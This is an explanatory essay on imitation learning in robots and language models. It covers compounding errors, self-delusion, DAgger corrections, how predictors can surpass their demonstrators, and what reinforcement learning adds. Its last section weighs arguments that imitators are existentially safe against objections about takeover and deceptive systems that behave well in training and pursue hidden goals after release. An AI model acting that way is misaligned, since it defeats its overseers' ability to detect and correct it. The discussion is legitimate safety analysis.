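A predicted token can match the writer's exactly, but a predicted steering angle will nearly always be slightly off. If the deviation grows by 10 per cent at each step, an error of 0.001 degrees becomes about 14 degrees after 100 steps. If it shrinks by 10 per cent at each step, the total deviation never exceeds 0.01 degrees, even if every step adds a new error of 0.001 degrees.

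*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a system of the second kind may be unsafe even if the demonstrator is smooth and completely predictable. The learner faces two possible systems and has too little data to tell which is real. The demonstrator's reactions keep the real system stable but would destabilise the other one. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the demonstrator poorly. A learner that imitates well must therefore destabilise one of the two systems by its own reactions, and its errors then grow exponentially.

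This proof covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state, however they learned from the records. It may not apply to a machine that commits to several actions at a time, which roboticists call action chunking, or one that learns from sufficiently varied demonstrations. But if the system is unstable on its own, like a pole balanced on one end, no method that learns only from the demonstrator's normal runs can rule out exponential growth in errors.

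### Taking one's own actions as evidence

Language models have a different problem with their own mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

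The researchers then edited the earlier turns to contain a chosen proportion of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the less often the models added correctly at turn 100, even though adding correctly to a wrong total counted as correct. Larger models were no less affected. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show the effect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that wrong answers earlier in a conversation could also mislead proprietary models, including on questions where they had started out confident.

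Sinha and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from training on prediction, which is plausible. Whoever wrote a page of wrong totals was probably careless, so an accurate predictor should expect more wrong totals. This inference is sensible when someone else wrote the page, but it goes wrong when the model wrote the page itself.

The smallest example of this mistake in Ortega and colleagues' paper has two boxes, one with a prize in it and the other with a frog. A demonstrator who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The imitator learns from records that show which box the demonstrator opened and what was inside, but not how the demonstrator knew. If the prize is equally often in each box, the imitator learns two things:

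- the demonstrator opens box 1 half the time;
- whichever box the demonstrator opens, it contains the prize.

Both are perfectly accurate predictions about the demonstrator. But when the imitator has to act, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prize is in box 1, given that the demonstrator opened box 1, is

(1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

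The imitator has applied this to its own choice, which had nothing to do with where the prize was. The remedy is the rule in Ortega's 2026 theorem that an agent's own actions are not evidence about the world. If the imitator treats its action as an intervention, written do(open 1), the probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at ½, and so does the predicted chance of finding it. The imitator still doesn't know where the prize is, so it finds the frog half the time. The correction becomes useful when the imitator can try again.

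Suppose the imitator in the slot machine example doesn't know which of the five machines is best, picks number 3 at random, and loses. The demonstrator would be six times as likely to pick number 3 if it were the best (0.6 against 0.1), while a loss is a third as likely on the best machine (0.25 against 0.75). If the imitator counts its own choice as evidence, it multiplies these two ratios and doubles the odds that number 3 is the best, despite the loss. In one run that Ortega and colleagues report, such an imitator played number 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, when number 1 was the best. If the imitator counts only the result as evidence, each loss on a machine divides its odds of being the best by three, so the imitator tries other machines and tends to settle on the best one.

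Without this rule, more data or a larger network would not help, because the demonstrator who produced the records had information that the imitator lacks. Writers, too, often know things that they don't put on the page. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can't determine who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then becomes part of the text. People who name an author usually know who it was, so the model then writes as though Maxwell were the author.

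### Corrections from the demonstrator

The best-known remedy for compounding errors is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's records.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each one.
4. Add the answers to the records, train again and repeat.

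With DAgger, the error rate is measured in situations the machine itself reaches, so the bound grows only in proportion to T if mistakes are recoverable. Ortega and colleagues propose a similar procedure against self-delusion, in which a demonstrator who knows the hidden fact reveals the right action after the imitator has chosen its own. An imitator that already predicted the demonstrator perfectly would gain little from DAgger, but it would still need Ortega and colleagues' procedure if it didn't know the hidden fact.

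Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, tested corrections on two small language models that were learning to fix bugs in real software, with a larger model as the demonstrator. Each turn was randomly assigned to the student or the demonstrator, and the student took more of the turns as training went on. At every turn, the student learned to predict what the demonstrator would have done. The table shows how many of 466 test problems each student solved.

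| Training | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitating the demonstrator's own runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts alone, demonstrator's probabilities guide it | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Shared turns with corrections | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The comparison between corrections and plain imitation is better evidence than the comparison with reinforcement learning, which used only 293 problems while the other methods drew on more than 2,000. Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's probabilities were from the demonstrator's in situations the student had created. With plain imitation, the gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With corrections, it stayed near 0.10. We would expect this if plain imitation was fitting the demonstrator's situations at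 the expense of the student's own.

Corrections take a lot of the demonstrator's time. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) proposes that coding agents, instead of people, examine a robot's failures and generate the corrective demonstrations. Recoveries can also be included in the original records. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording, so the demonstrator has to keep getting back on course. They proved that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially, and it doesn't require anyone to watch the machine act. In a simulation of a running robot, adding noise worked about as well as repeated corrections.

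### Failures that corrections don't fix

Some failures that look like compounding errors have another cause. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), the success rate on two animal-tracking tasks was zero after ordinary imitation and still zero after DAgger, a method designed to reduce compounding errors.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots often fail because most robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames but imitate people who remember what they have been doing. In a simulated furniture task, a robot repeatedly lined itself up with a table leg without ever gripping it. Each movement was something a person might do at that point, but a person would have remembered already doing it. Three rounds of corrections reduced other mistakes, such as missed insertions, but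 did not stop these loops, because the corrections came from the same kind of demonstrator, whose memory the robot still had no access to.

Action chunking helps with this because a robot that commits to several movements at a time has fewer chances to switch plans. Zeng and colleagues conclude that this is the main reason chunking works, and that compounding errors matter much less once there are 200 or more demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues had found that chunking helps even when the demonstrator relies on nothing hidden. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this result may be due to limited training data or an unreliable demonstrator.

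A longer memory removed the need for long chunks. With 1,000 demonstrations, robots that saw 12 to 20 frames and frequently re-planned succeeded 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 90.6 per cent for the best robot that saw only two frames. The improvement is small, and longer memory brings a risk called causal confusion. A driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so a policy that receives its recent actions as input may learn to repeat them instead of responding to the road. It would predict most recorded actions correctly but fail to brake for a new obstacle.

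### Practice, and where imitation ends

A machine can also learn from the results of its own actions. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Among people who choose at random, an eighth win with three diamonds and a quarter win after starting with a heart. A machine that imitates the winners will therefore start with a heart two times in three. This is a mistake, because if it started with a diamond, it would always choose two more and win.

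If developers retrain the predictor on its own winning games, the chance that it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, and approaches certainty. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated retraining of this kind also removes self-delusion, without help from an expert.

Choosing which games the machine copies by their results goes beyond imitation, even though each round uses the same log loss. Reinforcement learning goes beyond imitation for the same reason. Corrections, noisy demonstrations, longer memory and the rule about interventions are all still compatible with imitation, because the target is always what the demonstrator would do. Always taking the most likely action is a borderline case. It needs no reward, but it replaces the demonstrator's policy with a different one, which may be better or worse.

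Corrections require more than the existing records that premise (2) relies on. Nobody can ask millions of writers how they would have continued from the middle of a model's mistaken answer. Some of their text shows people noticing and fixing errors, but writers usually remove their mistakes before publishing, so the records often lack the examples of recovery that would help a model most.

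## Can a predictor outdo the people it learned from?

The proof for premise (3) shows that a perfect copy of a person is exactly as capable as that person. But a language model learns from millions of people, and combining what they wrote can make it more capable than any one of them, even if it isn't trained with a reward.

### Cancelling out mistakes

Suppose three people answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. Each gets 70 per cent right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least two of them are, which happens on

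0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784,

or 78.4 per cent, of the questions. With eleven such people, the majority would be right 92 per cent of the time.

A model that learns to predict all three, without knowing who wrote which answer, gives each answer a probability equal to the share of people who chose it. If two say yes and one says no, it gives "yes" a probability of two-thirds. Sampling from these probabilities is the same as copying one of the three at random, so the model is still right 70 per cent of the time. If it always gives the most likely answer, it sides with the majority and is right 78.4 per cent of the time.

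*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that plain sampling can never beat the best contributor if everyone is equally likely to have answered each question, since an average can't exceed the largest number in it. To beat that contributor, the model has to favour likely answers more than the record does. Developers control this with a setting called temperature, τ. The computer raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At 0.001, the model practically always gives the most likely answer.

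They tested this on chess, with transformers of 50 million weights that learned to predict the written records of games from the website Lichess. The networks never saw a board or the rules. Each learned only from players rated below a set limit, then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks limited to ratings of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. The network limited to 1000 was much stronger than the players it learned from, since a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95 per cent.

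Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the network's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points a move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player often makes reasonable moves until one serious blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so any one blunder gets few votes.

The effect vanished at ordinary temperatures, and a network that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not clearly surpass them at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same. The stronger players' moves did vary less, as this explanation requires. But the evidence for it is thin, because the study compared only three groups of players and measured variety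 only in common positions.

### Joining what different people know

Voting doesn't help when most people make the same mistake. A model can still do well if the people who understand a subject write most of the text about it. Suppose a lawyer gets 90 per cent of legal questions right but only 10 per cent of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Over both subjects, each is right half the time. If each writes nine-tenths of the answers in their own subject, a model that samples from its predictions is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent, of the time in both subjects. If they wrote equally about both, it would be right only half the time.

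Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, prove that, for two experts, such a gain depends on a tendency for the expert who is better on a question to be more likely to have written about it. They then trained language models on simulated experts' paragraphs about fictional people and places, so that the models couldn't already know the facts. In one experiment, each expert knew 20 per cent of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. A model trained on 100 of these experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly, because the right answer to a question appeared about twenty times while the wrong answers were scattered. In another experiment, the experts specialised and each knew as little as 1 per cent of the facts, but the model was almost always right when there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew.

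Some questions, such as where a film's director was born, need knowledge that no single expert has. One expert may know who directed the film, and another where that director was born. A larger model, with a billion weights, answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a shortcut based on which names tend to occur together. When the model first wrote down the intermediate fact, such as the director's name, it answered more than 60 per cent correctly.

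These mechanisms have a limit, which is clearest for voting. If nobody would ever give a certain answer, its average probability is zero, and no sampling temperature can raise it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is not evidence that a model could find a solution beyond a human expert. Joining is less restricted, since a long enough chain of familiar steps can lead to a new result, as in many mathematical proofs. But the model in Abreu and colleagues' experiment needed tens of thousands of examples of joined facts to learn to join others, and their taxonomy leaves out the discovery of new skills.

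### A Go player with no human games

The best-known machine to go beyond the human record is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind published in 2017, which learned without human games. It was given only the rules and played against itself. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a network on human games, which predicted professionals' moves better but lost to AlphaGo Zero. Scientific American quotes two of the program's developers, Demis Hassabis and David Silver, who wrote that the technique was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

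Predicting experts and playing well are different goals once a machine is good enough. Log loss penalises a network for preferring a strong move that professionals hardly ever play, even if that move makes it more likely to win.

AlphaGo Zero's network still learned by prediction. It was trained to predict who would win and which move the program would choose after searching ahead. Because the search chose better moves than the network could choose alone, the network was always learning from a slightly stronger player. As the network improved, the search improved too, which gave the network better moves to predict. A predictor can far surpass people if something keeps supplying demonstrations that are better than theirs. Go's exact rules make it possible to search ahead, and the result of each game is beyond dispute. Most subjects people write about have neither advantage, but mathematics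 and programming come close, because a computer can often check an answer.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether reinforcement learning, the second stage of training for current systems, gives a model new abilities or only draws out ones it already has. This bears on premise (2) because if reinforcement learning only draws abilities out, the model must have learned them through prediction.

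The dispute began with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models many tries at each problem and counted it as solved if any try succeeded. Researchers call the share of problems solved this way pass@k, where k is the number of tries.

A small example shows why the number of tries matters. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30 per cent of tries and problem B on 2 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it solves A on 90 per cent of tries and never solves B. With one try at each problem, its average success rate rises from 16 to 45 per cent. With 256 tries at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

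Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's working on 25 school problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one correct solution for 24 of them. Two later experiments had similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 tries. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a model's score on a single try by 2.1 points but lowered its score over 64 tries from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

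Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base model and can't exceed it. They meant this as a criticism of reinforcement learning, but it is encouraging for the argument from prediction because it implies that models learned to solve these problems from text alone. But only their mathematics tests support this, because the programming and picture tests started from models that had already received some later training. Also, a model that solves a problem once in 256 tries and can't tell which try succeeded is much less capable than a person who simply solves it.

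Reinforcement learning that only draws out abilities a base model already has can still make it succeed at tasks it would almost never complete before. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and the base model gets each one right one time in ten. It would complete the proof about once in ten billion tries. If reinforcement learning raised its success rate at each step to nine in ten, it would complete the proof about a third of the time.

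### Tasks beyond the base model's reach

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k counts right answers that come from bad reasoning. They used another model to judge the reasoning as well as the answer, and by this measure the trained model did better than its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024. They also explain how rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time and faulty reasoning 20 per cent. A model that reasons soundly on half its tries then gets an average reward of 0.55. Sound reasoning scores 0.35 above this average and faulty reasoning 0.35 below it, so training favours sound reasoning even though nobody checks the reasoning itself.

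This objection can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand and had found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Problems that the starting model can't solve at all are a better test of whether reinforcement learning can add abilities.

The usual method compares several tries at the same problem, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If every try scores 0, the average is also 0, so the method learns nothing from that problem.

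In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) got round this by giving partial credit. They adapted puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 game about building factories that sort robots, to a programming language they had invented. On one family of puzzles, the starting model solved none in 128 tries. They first rewarded it for each test its program passed, until it occasionally produced a complete solution, and then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps it succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time, but then it improved suddenly and ended up solving all the test puzzles.

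This is hard to describe as only drawing out an existing ability. But Sun and colleagues found limits when they trained models to write simulations of bouncing balls. The models did fairly well on harder versions of familiar problems and on new combinations of skills, but badly on problems that required a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) found something similar in mathematics, where accuracy after reinforcement learning stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy.

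Results on combining skills are less consistent. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number from a given set of numbers using arithmetic, and the models learned to combine operations in patterns they had not seen in training. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model that could solve each problem separately to link three to five of them only if it had already seen examples linking two.

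Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation that fits most of these findings. They trained small networks from scratch on invented word problems that took two to ten operations, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. Reinforcement learning did not increase the number of these problems that a network could solve in 128 tries. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the network could solve only occasionally, enabled it to solve many more of the longer problems, including some with 15 to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning also extended its skills to a less familiar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, if about 1 per cent of the original training text had used that setting, but not if only 0.1 per cent had.

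So reinforcement learning seems to add abilities just beyond what prediction has taught. Yue and colleagues found that it added little in mathematics and programming, which already make up a large part of the training text. Since each round of training can make slightly harder problems solvable, many rounds could take a model far from where it started.

Imitation can also expand the range of problems a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that plain reinforcement learning barely changed the share of problems that models solved in 256 tries. When the models first imitated a teacher model's solutions to twenty problems at or beyond their limit in each of three rounds of training, the share rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models.

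Imitation did less well in an experiment with agents, which use tools over several steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions that need two searches, such as what nationality a film's director is. With 64 tries at each of 100 questions, the starting model could answer 77. It could answer 81 after reinforcement learning, but only 73 after imitating expert solutions to the same training problems. Reinforcement learning gained five questions and lost one relative to the starting model, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two methods is more convincing, because reinforcement learning succeeded on nine questions where imitation failed, and the reverse happened only once. However, the researchers assembled the expert solutions from the dataset's notes on which paragraphs held the answer,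 rather than collecting them from human experts, so the model could copy good searches without seeing how anyone had thought of them.

### Proofs that nobody had written

By late 2026, systems trained in both ways could finish many programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They had also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and computers had checked some of the proofs line by line. A model can't copy a proof that nobody has written, so in proving these theorems the systems outdid everyone whose work they learned from. Their developers built them without a model of the brain, which is strong evidence that a very wide range of intellectual work doesn't require one.

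It is much weaker evidence that imitation is enough. These systems were trained with reinforcement learning after they learned to predict text, and a system working on a proof can also make many attempts and discard the ones that fail. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, found that progress had sped up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics. It points out that answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, and that other kinds of task may not have improved as quickly. If prediction alone had caused the acceleration, we would have less reason to expect it to favour subjects with checkable answers.

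The proofs refute the claim that these systems can only repeat what people have already worked out. The narrower claim that they can't go beyond known concepts is close to Byrnes's doubt about whether a model with frozen weights could learn and extend a whole new field. Checking a proof by computer doesn't help decide this, because it shows that the proof is correct without showing whether its ideas are new.

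It is also hard to say what would count as going beyond known concepts. Mathematicians define each new concept in terms of older ones, so an eigenvector is, in a sense, only a combination of vectors, matrices and multiplication. It was a discovery because it simplified so much else. A fair test would therefore be whether a system introduces definitions that make later proofs shorter or easier to find, and whether mathematicians adopt them. The failures that Sun and colleagues and *OMEGA* report are some evidence that new strategies are harder for models than new combinations, but the models tested were from 2025 and mostly small, so the results may be weak evidence about the strongest systems now.

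### Resemblance to people as a safeguard

Sutton and others see an imitator's closeness to human behaviour as a defect, but Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, see it as a protection. They argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A machine that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a person.

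Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter discuss involve some component of the imitator developing its own goals. One, which they attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a machine able to predict how people plan must contain a component that can plan, and that this component might find that seizing power is the best way to achieve its goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. If the machine predicts how someone would order computer parts, the planning component may produce a list of emails to send, but no parts arrive unless something sends those emails. They add that predicting people requires the kind of planning people do, which rarely involves taking over the world as a precaution.

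David Krueger objects that a learner biased towards short descriptions might settle on "achieve this goal as well as possible", because that may be shorter than "achieve it as a person would". But the records it learns from are full of people who achieve their goals imperfectly. A predictor clever enough to take over the world should detect the difference between the best possible behaviour and what people do, and training would penalise it if it didn't.

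Paul Christiano objects that predictors like Solomonoff induction, which combine the predictions of many programs, might include programs that simulate intelligent beings. These beings might predict correctly for a while so that their program gains weight, and then make a deliberate mistake that serves their own ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would first have to pick our world out of all those they might want to influence. A program that picked out our world in the same way but left out the beings would be shorter. If describing the beings took even 50 bits, the shorter program would start with about 10¹⁵ times as much weight.

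Gwern Branwen describes a model that takes the text so far to be a story about an AI that conquers the world, and continues the story. On Cohen and Hutter's view, the model would be predicting what a human author would write. Human authors can write that a character takes over the world, but they don't know how to do it, so the story would not contain a working plan.

The objection Cohen and Hutter discuss most adapts an argument by Evan Hubinger and others about deceptive systems. A part of the network with its own goals might imitate people perfectly during training, so that training didn't change it, and then pursue those goals after release. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a part would form beliefs about a future after training, since it wouldn't need them to improve predictions. They also argue that training would gradually remove it, because its only useful job would be to approve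 the output of whatever part does the imitating, and "a rock could do that". They admit that this second reply is not decisive, because it depends on how the network is built. If the same weights did both the imitating and the scheming, for example, the reply would need a more careful version.

Their replies seem strongest against objections in which the imitator does things that no person in the records has done. The main argument is weaker on what counts as resembling a person. A model that combines the knowledge of a virologist, a programmer and a lawyer is easy to distinguish from any of them, and a million copies of one ordinary person, all working at once, could do things that no individual ever has. Neither example is a reason to think the machine would want to harm anyone, but both weaken the inference that an imitation of people could not do what no person has done. The argument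 also assumes a good imitator, and a poorer one may drift into situations that the records don't cover.

Cohen and Hutter do not extend their conclusion to systems that learn from reward. They consider highly competent agents trained to plan over long periods a serious danger, and want regulators to restrict them without burdening imitators. The leading systems of 2026 fall between the two, because they began as imitators and were then changed by reinforcement learning. Much of the protection that comes from imitating people may survive if that training only makes a model more reliable at what people already do. But if it teaches the model something no person has done, as AlphaGo Zero's training did, human behaviour can no longer be used to predict what the model will do.
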